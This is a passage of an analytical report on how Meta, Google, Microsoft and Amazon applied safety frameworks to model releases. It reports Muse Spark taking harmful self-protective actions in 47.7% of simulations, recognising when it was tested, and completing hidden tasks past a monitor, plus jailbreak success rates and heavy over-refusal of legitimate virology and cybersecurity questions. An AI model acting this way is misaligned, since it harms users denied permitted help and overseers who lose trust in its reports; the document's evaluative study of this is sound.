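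Meta also ran the tasks on three open-weight models that it did not name. The best one reached the lower mark on 29 of the 44 tasks, compared with 30 for Muse Spark. Anyone could already download that open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Muse Spark may still have been more useful to attackers in ways the tasks did not capture, but judging by Meta's most direct evidence, it added little to what they could already get.

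### Hacking and loss of control

Meta's framework for hacking risk starts with simple challenges that involve one target and few defences. A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. Muse Spark solved 79% of Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, within ten attempts, so it needed harder tests.

Irregular, a security company, tested the model 20 times on each of ten simulated attacks across several connected computers. The model never completed an attack. It scouted the networks competently and sometimes broke into a first machine, but it could not move from there to the others. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software, it succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated the hacking risk as moderate or lower.

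That rating fits the framework's main example of a high-risk result, a complete attack on a realistic network that sets off no alarms. The rating is less certain because Meta also lists, among the harder tests, automating any single step that currently holds attackers back. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks drawn from different stages of an attack, and Meta conceded that reliable help with single stages could be valuable to someone who can do the rest. The published results group these tasks by stage but don't show which stages hold attackers back.

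To assess the risk of losing control, Meta examined whether Muse Spark could undermine testing before release or automated monitoring afterwards. A model could undermine testing by speeding up AI research so much that testers cannot keep up. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of programming tasks that take a professional more than an hour, below Meta's warning level of about 50%. In a set of machine-learning competitions, it won a medal 15.8% of the time, far below Meta's threshold of 60%. When Meta told it to complete a hidden task alongside its main one while a monitor watched, it completed both in 8.8% of attempts.

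Muse Spark's limited abilities were more reassuring than its behaviour. In simulations where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by doing harm, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest rate it would accept, and applies that limit only to models with stronger abilities. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, also found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined, which Apollo said made it difficult to tell whether good behaviour was real or adopted for the test.

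Meta rated this risk, too, as moderate or lower. It found that Muse Spark rarely showed awareness of being tested during the weapons evaluations (at most 2.1% on any test) and that its scores on them matched those of comparable models. The rating therefore depends mainly on the model's limited capabilities, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might be rated a higher risk.

### The safeguards and how well Meta tested them

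Meta's rules required it to reduce the risk to moderate, so it trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, added filters to the assistant, and set up systems to deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. It did not describe all of these safeguards, saying that doing so would help attackers.

The published evidence is mostly about refusals. On BioTIER, a set of 501 requests for dangerous biological information, Meta AI refused 98% of the plain requests and more than 90% under each of five tricks for disguising them, such as rewriting a request as a poem. Meta's framework gives, as an example of an acceptable result, a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when users disguise the requests with typical tricks.

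Meta AI passed easily, but the second pass mark is low. A model could give harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests and still meet it. Meta published both pass marks the day before the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose them before seeing the results.

The five tricks were fixed templates, but a determined attacker changes approach after each refusal. Meta tested attacks that adapt in this way on a broader set of harmful requests, such as how to steal a car. Testers used increasingly sophisticated attacks, ending with an AI attacker that adapted over several turns. Together, these attacks drew harmful answers to 52% of the requests from Meta AI's "thinking" mode. The figure had been 63% until Meta changed the assistant's instructions shortly before launch. Real attackers would have found it harder, because the testers had automated access that the public lacked and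 Meta's misuse monitoring was not running.

However, Meta only planned to look into adaptive attacks on its weapons safeguards. Its framework requires "strong additional evidence" that safeguards can withstand attack before it releases a high-risk model, and tests with five fixed templates are weak evidence. Monitoring may have compensated for this, but Meta published no results for it. Meta's conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable is plausible for a chat service, where it can watch and ban users, but would not apply to a model running on someone else's computer.

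The safeguards also made the product less useful to some people. Biosecurity experts had marked 63 of the virology test's questions as ones a model should refuse, although many would also interest legitimate scientists. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6% and GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%. Meta said it might create a way for researchers to get these answers. In its default mode, Meta AI also refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions.

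The framework deserves most of the credit for the weapons safeguards. Meta had a published rule and a documented finding that triggered it, and it cited the rule as its reason. Commercial motives would have pushed Meta towards an assistant that refused less. California's law on safety frameworks may also have played a part. The safeguards made the public assistant more restricted than the one Meta could have offered, but there is no sign that the finding delayed the launch.

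### Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta released two more versions over the next three months. Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta's counterpart to Google's Deep Think, has several copies of the model work on a problem together. Muse Spark 1.1 was a more capable general model, which Meta used in its own assistant and offered to outside developers through an API. The table gives Meta's ratings before safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated every risk as moderate or lower.

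| Model and report date | Access | Chemical and biological | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 28 April 2026 | Meta AI | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, 3 June 2026 | Meta AI | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July 2026 | Meta AI and API | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

For Contemplating, Meta ran only the tests that it expected extra reasoning to affect. In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the score on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens rose from 55.7% to 60.9%, and refusals on BioTIER fell from 98% to 95.4%. Meta kept the same safeguards. It did not repeat the tests of hacking by AI agents, because users of the chat service could not connect the model to the tools an attack would need. That is reasonable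 for a chat service, but it means Meta inferred the hacking rating from the earlier model.

Version 1.1 needed a fuller assessment because developers could build their own agents with it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records a large improvement in hacking. The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on the first attempt, up from 65.4%, and 59% of CyberGym, up from 43.5%. Its success rate on the simulated network attacks rose from zero to only 0.5%, but under Meta's framework a single complete attack on a realistic network can be enough for a high-risk rating if the model also avoids detection. Rivals were still well ahead, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at the same attacks, but Meta did not use their lead as a reason to rate its own model lower.

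Meta said in April that it was working to make the model harder to jailbreak before offering an API, and the July results support this. Under the July test conditions, attackers making the broad set of harmful requests succeeded 25.2% of the time against the first Muse Spark and 0.5% of the time against version 1.1. The rate of harmful actions in the self-protection simulations fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta thus gave outside developers wide access only after it had reduced weaknesses that mattered more with an API. This order fits its framework, although a company might also start with its own products for ordinary business reasons.

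### What the 2026 framework allows

Meta changed the label on its high tier from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" a day before it released Muse Spark, a high-risk model. The condition for release stayed much the same, so Meta could probably have released the model under either version, though the timing looks suspicious.

The larger change is to Meta's instruction for critical-risk models, which went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta can now continue developing such a model if it considers the catastrophic risks acceptable.

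The new rules are stricter in other respects. Under the old comparison with existing tools, Muse Spark might have counted as moderate risk, since an open-weight model did almost as well on the bottleneck tasks. Under the new rules, a model is high risk if it could be a material factor in an attack. Meta also now decides which catastrophes to guard against by asking what attackers could achieve without any general-purpose AI. But it has kept the old comparison in its definition of uplift studies, which measure a model against existing AI.

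Meta also closed two gaps that had made Llama 4 hard to judge. The framework now covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's earlier models, even if it trails the industry's leaders. Meta must also publish a report stating the model's risk level with each frontier release.

Meta requires the risk to be moderate or lower after safeguards, whether it hosts a model or releases the weights. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who have API access and use the best available jailbreaks. For open weights, it also considers attackers who retrain the model to change its behaviour. Meta promises that before it releases a model's weights, it will train the model on dangerous subjects itself to find out how capable an attacker could make it.

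### Wang's explanation for the closed weights

Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave his first interview about Muse Spark in May 2026, to the technology podcast Core Memory (*Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*). In June he told Bloomberg that Meta had kept the model closed after early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. He added that Meta's old approach to open source no longer suited its most advanced models.

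The test results partly support this explanation. Meta found a high biological risk, and the safeguards it used to reduce that risk would mostly fail on a downloaded copy. Under its own rules, Meta could hardly have published Muse Spark's weights in that form.

But the published assessment does not show that Meta tested the model for an open release and found it too dangerous. Meta left retraining by attackers out of the tests because it assumed that users would not have the weights, so it had already decided on a closed release when it set the tests' scope. Earlier tests may have led to that decision, as Wang's account implies, but Meta has not published any. Wang is not a neutral source, because he ran the unit that built the model and, as chief AI officer, was one of the two people responsible for its risk rating.

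Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights closed. It had hired Wang in June 2025 in a $14 billion deal because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, felt the company was falling behind, according to Core Memory. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Meta wanted to sell its own AI products, and publishing the weights would have let competitors run the model and sell access to it. The mixed reception of Llama 4 had also given Meta less reason to continue open releases.

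Meta had also begun to move away from open models before Muse Spark existed. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that senior members of the new unit, including Wang, had discussed giving up Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. Later that month Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. He gave safety as the reason, but he was writing about future systems in general and had no test result to cite.

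Meta's launch-day safety post gave no reason for keeping the weights closed. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, Ars Technica reported. Wang explained the decision later, when Meta already had to defend it. Fortune (2026) described the change simply as a pivot by a company that was originally committed to open models.

The framework therefore deserves partial credit for the closed weights. The biological finding was real, and the framework made it a sufficient reason not to publish them. But Meta was already considering a closed model, stood to gain from one, and would probably have kept the weights closed even if the tests had found less risk.

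### Open weights again, six months later

Meta soon returned to open releases. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). A model of that size may fall outside the framework, which covers only models that are highly capable or took a very large amount of computing to train.

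The release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October was far more significant. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and advertises that it can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, the successor to the model Meta rated in July. The release included fine-tuning software, which is useful to researchers and businesses but also to anyone who wants to remove the model's safeguards.

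*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its risk framework. For an open release, this should mean that the risk stayed moderate even after Meta had tried to retrain the model as an attacker would. That standard is demanding for a model whose predecessor was high risk in biology, and possibly in hacking, only three months before. Because more training in refusing requests would not be enough to meet it, Meta would have had to remove dangerous abilities in a way that is hard to reverse, or show that the model could not contribute much to an attack even without safeguards.

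The most useful evidence would be the open model's scores on the 44 bottleneck tasks after Meta had trained it on dangerous biology. Under the framework, a move from closed to open weights is also a reason to update a model's safety report promptly. In April, Meta postponed the full assessment for new biological weapons. That assessment matters more for this release than for any earlier Muse model because skilled groups can now connect the model to specialist software and work in private.

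Meta may have reversed course for reasons other than better safeguards. In September, Zuckerberg said he was more worried about a few laboratories controlling very capable AI than about wide access to it, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. If that view drove the October release, Meta's preference for openness had returned, and the company needed to show that its framework could still stop a release that the chief executive wanted. The public statement that the model met the thresholds does not show whether the framework could do so.

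## Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, released first to cyber defenders

Two days before Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, Google released its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public. For the previous 13 days, Google had limited outside access to vetted teams that defend computer systems against attack. It released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in much the same way, again with a 13-day wait.

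Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". Google gave developers, businesses, scientists and consumers access on 13 October, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google announced Carbon on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it Google's strongest model and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google opened access to Carbon on 10 November.

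Both launches count as changed in form because a narrow group got access to each model before everyone else. It is less clear how much of this change was due to Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

### From Flash Cyber to the Fairwind Program

An AI model that searches for software flaws can help defenders fix them or help attackers break in, so it matters who gets the model first. Before launching Argon, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, in July 2026.

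On 2 September Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gives chosen organisations early access to its most advanced models for cyber defence. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says this gives defenders a "vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the same abilities. The program started with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Members use it with CodeMender, a Google tool that helps them find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work.

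Fairwind had more than 650 members from the start. They include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google gives priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals, power networks and banks, and companies whose software many others depend on. One fix to widely used software can protect millions of people whose employers would not qualify for the program.

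Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may carry out tasks that could serve attack or defence, such as simulating an authorised attack or taking malware apart, but only for defence or academic research. They must limit access to their own security teams, use phishing-resistant logins, and track which employees use the model. They may not share or resell access.

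Google depends on its members to enforce several of these rules. With more than 650 organisations in the program, a stolen account or a dishonest employee at one of them is a realistic concern. The program also has a commercial side, since organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team and Google directs those that are not yet customers to a guide on getting started.

The public can learn little about the specialised models. Google DeepMind lists a model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, dated the day Fairwind opened, but no separate card for either Flash Cyber model. Kevin Bankston had warned of this gap in 2025. However, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card may also cover the cyber version.

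### What Google found in Argon

Argon is a general model, but it was better at some security work than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the specialised model Google had kept inside Fairwind. The security company Wiz ran a test in which a model probes live web systems without seeing their source code. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Argon beat Flash Cyber at mapping the places an attacker could target, finding flaws and producing evidence that the flaws were real. Google says Argon can find, confirm and repair critical flaws without human help.

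In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's critical capability levels (CCLs) for biological weapons and for hacking. In February, Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the alert threshold for hacking but below the CCL.

Argon completed all 12 simulated attacks in a test, while the previous generation of Gemini completed five. Google had relied on a similar test to clear Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when that model completed none of 13 simulated attacks. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. But Google could no longer point to whole attacks that its model failed to complete, as it had with Gemini 3 Pro.

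A perfect score also leaves Argon's true ability unknown, because the test included no harder tasks. "Could not rule out" is therefore a fair description. The result does not prove that Argon had reached the CCL, because real networks may have defences that a simulation lacks, including staff who notice an intruder. To measure Argon's ability more precisely, Google would need harder simulations or a study of how much the model helps human attackers.

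Google assessed Argon's weapons-related capabilities against both the CCL and the lower tracked capability level. It also had outsiders test the model, and examined whether Argon recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. Underperformance is less of a concern in the hacking simulations because Argon completed them all.

Google was more confident in its assessment of the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research beyond human control. It found no significant speedup in the research process as a whole. Argon was automating some of the work, but people were still involved.

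### Safeguards for the public, fewer for defenders

Google released Argon without first settling its doubts about the model, as it had done with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It applied safeguards and argued that they reduced the risk below the level at which it would have to withhold the model.

The safeguards begin with training. Google can also intervene as the model produces an answer, monitor use after launch and take action against accounts. It ran coverage tests to measure how much of the range of harmful requests the safeguards catch, and robustness tests to measure how well they resist attempts to get round them. Both included hacking and biological harm.

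Some of Argon's other protections help an honest user whose AI agent goes wrong or follows an attacker's instructions. Riley reported that separate monitors check the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. Google also says Argon is its best model yet at resisting instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads. These measures do much less against a user who wants to cause harm, since the agent is then doing what its user intended.

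Google's framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Argon met a fixed standard.

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Fairwind members received a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails. The people who had the model first therefore had the version most useful for hacking. That is reasonable if the vetting works, because a guardrail that stops an attacker from writing an exploit also stops a defender from checking whether a flaw is real. Google announced the removal of only the cyber guardrails, so Fairwind members should not have gained extra help with biological weapons.

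Google lists the Fairwind Program among Argon's safeguards, as its framework allows. Google replaced limits on what the model would do for Fairwind members with limits on who could use it.

Google's own teams also received the version without cyber guardrails, and thousands of employees were already using Argon by the day of the announcement. The framework permits this too, because it requires the remaining risk of misuse to be acceptable only before a model is deployed externally. A malicious employee could do harm with such a model, but under its rules Google relies mainly on security measures to address that danger.

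The framework's exception for low-risk releases to trusted testers would be a stretch for a program with hundreds of member organisations and a model without cyber guardrails. Google may not have needed the exception, since it said on 30 September that internal and external red teams had already tested the safeguards. But the safety report is dated October, so defenders had the model before the public could read the findings.

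### What changed during the 13 days

On 30 September, Google said that it was still adjusting Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers and strengthening safeguards against hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before the wider launch. This explanation is more credible because those areas include the two in which Google could not rule out a CCL. Google was also more specific than it had been about Gemini 3 Deep Think.

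However, a statement from the first day of the wait shows only what Google planned. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on the day the public got the model. The best evidence would come from having the same attackers try to get past the guardrails of 30 September and those of 13 October. If far fewer attacks succeeded against the later guardrails, the wait made the public version safer, but if the results were the same, it did little more than delay the release.

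The early testers were better placed to improve some safeguards than others. Security teams can tell Google when a guardrail blocks legitimate work, or when a harmless-looking request would help an intruder. But they had the version without cyber guardrails, so their ordinary use would not show how well those guardrails worked. Google would have needed them, or its red teams, to also test the guarded version. Experience in cybersecurity also does not qualify anyone to judge a model's advice about biological viruses or toxins.

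The head start is also a poor response to the biological finding. A hospital can patch its software before attackers get a new model, but two weeks is too short to protect people against a new pathogen. The staged release could reduce biological risk only by giving Google more time to work on the safeguards.

Carbon's release gives some reason to think that Google waited a fixed time rather than until testers were satisfied. Google announced each model on a Wednesday and opened it on the Tuesday 13 days later. Carbon scored nine points above Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Google advertised its cybersecurity abilities more strongly, so the two models would probably have needed different lengths of time if Google had been waiting for testers to be satisfied.

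Two cases are too few to rule out coincidence. A fixed period can also be a sensible safety measure, since it tells defenders how long they have and gives Google time to find problems. But a schedule that always opens a model on day 13 protects people only if a bad result can interrupt it, and neither launch shows whether one could.

Google also seems to have moved quickly with Argon. On 30 September it said that wider access would start with paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers. The page for its 13 October announcement is titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Any stage reserved for paying customers was therefore very short or never happened.

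### Whether 13 days is long enough

One objection to the staged launches is that 13 days is too short to matter. Flynn wrote that defenders with CodeMender can produce tested repairs in minutes instead of weeks, but they still have to install them. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

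Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world, one that exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier frontier models had missed. Zorz noted that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had repaired it. Google's engineers were also using Argon to rewrite more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core in a safer programming language. The rewritten code still had to go through audits, tests and review before Google could use it. An ordinary repair is a much smaller job, but people must also check it before they can rely on it.

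The objection is weaker if defenders kept an advantage after the public release, which they could because the public version had guardrails and the Fairwind version did not. As long as the guardrails hold, a security team can get help from Argon that a criminal with an ordinary account cannot. This difference between versions probably protects people more than the difference in release dates. A reliable way around the guardrails would therefore do more damage than a shorter wait before public release, since it would give attackers much of what Google had reserved for defenders.

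Argon's public release relies heavily on its guardrails. Google restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to Fairwind members because it was useful for hacking as well as defence. Six weeks after launching that model, Google had released Argon to the public, even though Argon had beaten it in Wiz's test.

The 13-day delay took up nearly half of the 28 days that Argon was Google's newest frontier model before Carbon replaced it. Most customers could not use Argon during the delay. Google had already published Argon's prices, which suggests that the product was otherwise close to ready. A company that expects its model to stay at the front for only a few weeks loses a noticeable share of its best selling period by waiting two weeks.

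### The framework, the government and Anthropic's example

Google's framework best explains the safeguards on the public version. The current framework was published in April, more than five months before the launch. Google could not rule out two CCLs, so its rules required it to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release. Commercial pressure alone would have favoured fewer refusals. Rival models and the law may have led Google to add some safeguards anyway, but the framework is the main reason for those against hacking and biological weapons.

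The framework explains the order of release less well. It allows Google to give a model to a small group under looser safeguards, but it does not require the company to start with cyber defenders or to wait for any particular period. Google could have kept Argon internal until the guardrails were ready and then released it to everyone at once. Fairwind already existed four weeks before the Argon announcement, so Google may have planned to release its next strong model through the program regardless of the final test results.

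A US government review may also have caused the 13-day wait. Google said on 30 September that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for pre-release access, under which officials can examine a leading model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare. The wait would fit within that period. If the review had to finish before anyone outside Google used the model, it was over by 30 September and cannot explain the wait. But Google described the process as ongoing, which suggests that officials may have been examining Argon while defenders used it.

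Even so, government testing would explain only why the public had to wait. Officials could have examined the model without Google giving it to hundreds of companies, and their tests did not require a version without cyber guardrails. No public evidence shows that the government asked Google to start with defenders. But testing alone could have delayed the public launch, so the 13-day wait cannot be attributed entirely to the framework.

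Anthropic had already released a model to defenders first. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Google followed a similar sequence with Argon, but took 13 days instead of about two months.

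The precedent probably influenced Google, although the company has not said so. It showed that a laboratory could temporarily hold back a leading model without losing its place in the market. It also made an immediate public release harder to defend, because a company that didn't give defenders access first would have had to explain why its model needed less care than Anthropic's. Google might have felt that pressure even without a framework of its own.

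Sceptics can also see a limited release as marketing, as some did with VASA-1 and Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore partly real, even if the publicity also helped Anthropic.

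Google used the announcement to promote Argon. It published results on 18 benchmarks, and VentureBeat counted 12 on which Argon led outright, according to Riley. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Google reported 77.9% for Argon and 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released the week before. By announcing Argon early, Google could claim the lead while it was still working on the safeguards.

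Marketing explains the early announcement better than the restricted access. Google could have published the same charts and sold the model to everyone that day, which would have brought in more money. A shortage of computing power is a more plausible commercial reason for the restriction. Google had raised Argon's maximum response length from 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to a million, so some tasks could need a lot of computing power. The plan to serve paying customers first would also have helped control demand. But limited capacity would not explain why Google chose security teams to go first, or why it removed the cyber guardrails for them.

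The framework therefore deserves partial credit for Argon's staged release. It gave Google a documented reason to delay general release until the safeguards were ready, but the government's process and Anthropic's example could have led to a similar launch. The case is weaker for Carbon, which was still missing from Google's index of model cards on 23 November, almost two weeks after its public release. Without a documented finding, it is unclear whether Google restricted Carbon because it had measured a danger or because it was following a routine it had begun with Argon.

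Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and again restricted access to a cyber version. If the company routinely makes separate versions, it can give the public a model with guardrails immediately and reserve the less restricted one for vetted users. Google would lose fewer sales this way than by delaying the release, but the guardrails would have to work from the first day.

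## Microsoft and Amazon, a skipped review, a delayed feature and models cleared for release

Microsoft and Amazon have had fewer occasions than Google or Meta to hold back a powerful model of their own. For several years Microsoft built its most advanced products on models from its partner OpenAI, and Amazon's own models have been less capable than the leading ones. The first known launch at either company to conflict with a safety review involved an OpenAI model.

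### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model was first released or later used in another product. They had set up the process in 2021, before any regulation required it, and had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* dates the statement to 26 October. A joint board can be a stronger check than an internal committee because the partners do not always agree on what to launch.

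In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied his account and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

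Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Their investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft has admitted that the review did not happen, but the claim about OpenAI's advice rests on the journalists' sources. If it is true, Microsoft overrode that advice, which is more serious than forgetting a review.

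Early users ran into problems that a review might have caught. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022, and that it already misbehaved in ways that became notorious after the new Bing launched in February 2023. After the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The early complaints don't establish which model produced the bad replies, since GPT-4 supplied only some of the results. But Microsoft had about three months' warning that the product could misbehave with ordinary users, and it could have set the limit before the launch.

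The test did not break a published safety commitment, because the White House commitments came the following year and the board was an arrangement between two companies. Microsoft's later description of the board is harder to defend. Microsoft said GPT-4 had gone through the board's review, which could be literally true if the board examined the model before its wider launch, but readers would have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used it. Microsoft corrected that impression only after a former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper.

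The mistaken denial also suggests that Microsoft kept poor records of its own tests. If the spokesman answered in good faith, the company did not know, more than a year later, which model it had given users. A rule that certain models need a review cannot work if the product team or its managers don't record which model they are using.

### Recall and the promise to put security first

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots of what a person does on a computer so that they can search for it later. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June with a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Seventeen days before the announcement, chief executive Satya Nadella had told staff in a memo, which Microsoft published, to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, including the release of new features.

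Security researchers who examined early copies found that malware on a user's computer could read Recall's database, which held text from the screenshots. Researchers quickly built tools that could extract the data, so hackers would not have needed much skill, according to The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar*.

Microsoft first tried to fix the feature and keep the launch date. On 7 June it said it would switch Recall off by default, SecurityWeek reported. On 13 June, five days before the launch, it removed Recall from the new computers and said it would first offer a preview to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to test unfinished software. ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* quotes the company as saying these testers would help it meet its "high standards for quality and security".

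In September 2024 Microsoft described a redesigned Recall, which users would have to turn on and could remove from Windows. The computer would encrypt the screenshots, process them in an isolated area that other software cannot easily reach, and show them only after the user had signed in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. A filter would try to leave out passwords and card numbers. Windows Insiders received the preview in November, and Microsoft began the general release on 25 April 2025, a little over ten months after the original date.

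Recall therefore counts as both delayed and changed in form. The order of events suggests that the outcry caused the delay. Nadella's memo already applied when Microsoft announced Recall, but it did not lead the company to find or fix the weaknesses before setting a launch date, and Microsoft acted only after outsiders had demonstrated them.

Politicians were also putting pressure on Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back Wide Release of Criticized Windows AI Tool* (2024) linked the withdrawal to wider scrutiny of the company's security. DailyAI's *Microsoft delays Recall as it prioritizes security over AI* (2024) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress on the day the company pulled the feature and promised to put security ahead of AI development. Shipping Recall the following week would have been awkward after that promise.

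The memo may still have affected how far Microsoft went. Another company might have stopped at the changes of 7 June, which answered some of the criticism without a delay. Microsoft had just publicly told its staff that security mattered more than new features, so stopping there was harder to defend. The memo deserves a small share of the credit for how long and thorough the redesign was, and very little for the decision to delay the release.

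No frontier safety framework would have caught the problem with Recall, because the danger lay in how Windows stored private data, not in what an AI model could do. An older commitment was more relevant. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised that qualified experts from outside the product team would attack high-risk systems before deployment. Outsiders found Recall's weaknesses in less than three weeks. The commitment does not look effective, whether Microsoft did not treat a searchable record of everything on a person's screen as high-risk, its own testers missed the flaws, or managers knew of them and kept the release date.

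### Nova Premier, a pass with reservations

Most of the Amazon models on record passed their safety tests. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe how Amazon's responsible AI team tested Nova Premier, then its most capable model, against the three thresholds in the company's framework, and conclude that the model was safe for public release.

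| Area | Main tests | Outside reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Four benchmarks, and 120 biology prompts that experts scored | Nemesys Insights | An ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold |
| Hacking | Knowledge questions, 40 practical challenges, and exercises in writing malware and finding flaws | None named | Below the threshold |
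| Automated AI research | Machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, and 100 rounds of simulated teamwork between AI agents | METR | Below the threshold |

The weapons result was the most concerning. Nova Premier scored 48% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, compared with 34% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nemesys then gave Nova Premier 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three specialists independently scored each answer.

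The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues reported a 61% failure rate on such prompts. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys called its analysis limited and exploratory. It concluded that the model routinely showed an ability an attacker would need, but that this ability would not be enough to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

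That is a much weaker reassurance than "safe for public release". Amazon's framework has one threshold in each area and, unlike Google's, no alert threshold below it, so a model with a necessary part of a dangerous ability gets the same treatment as a harmless one. Amazon promised more rigorous studies of later models but reported no new safeguard for this one, even though the specialists had found that the model answered most of the prompts it should have refused.

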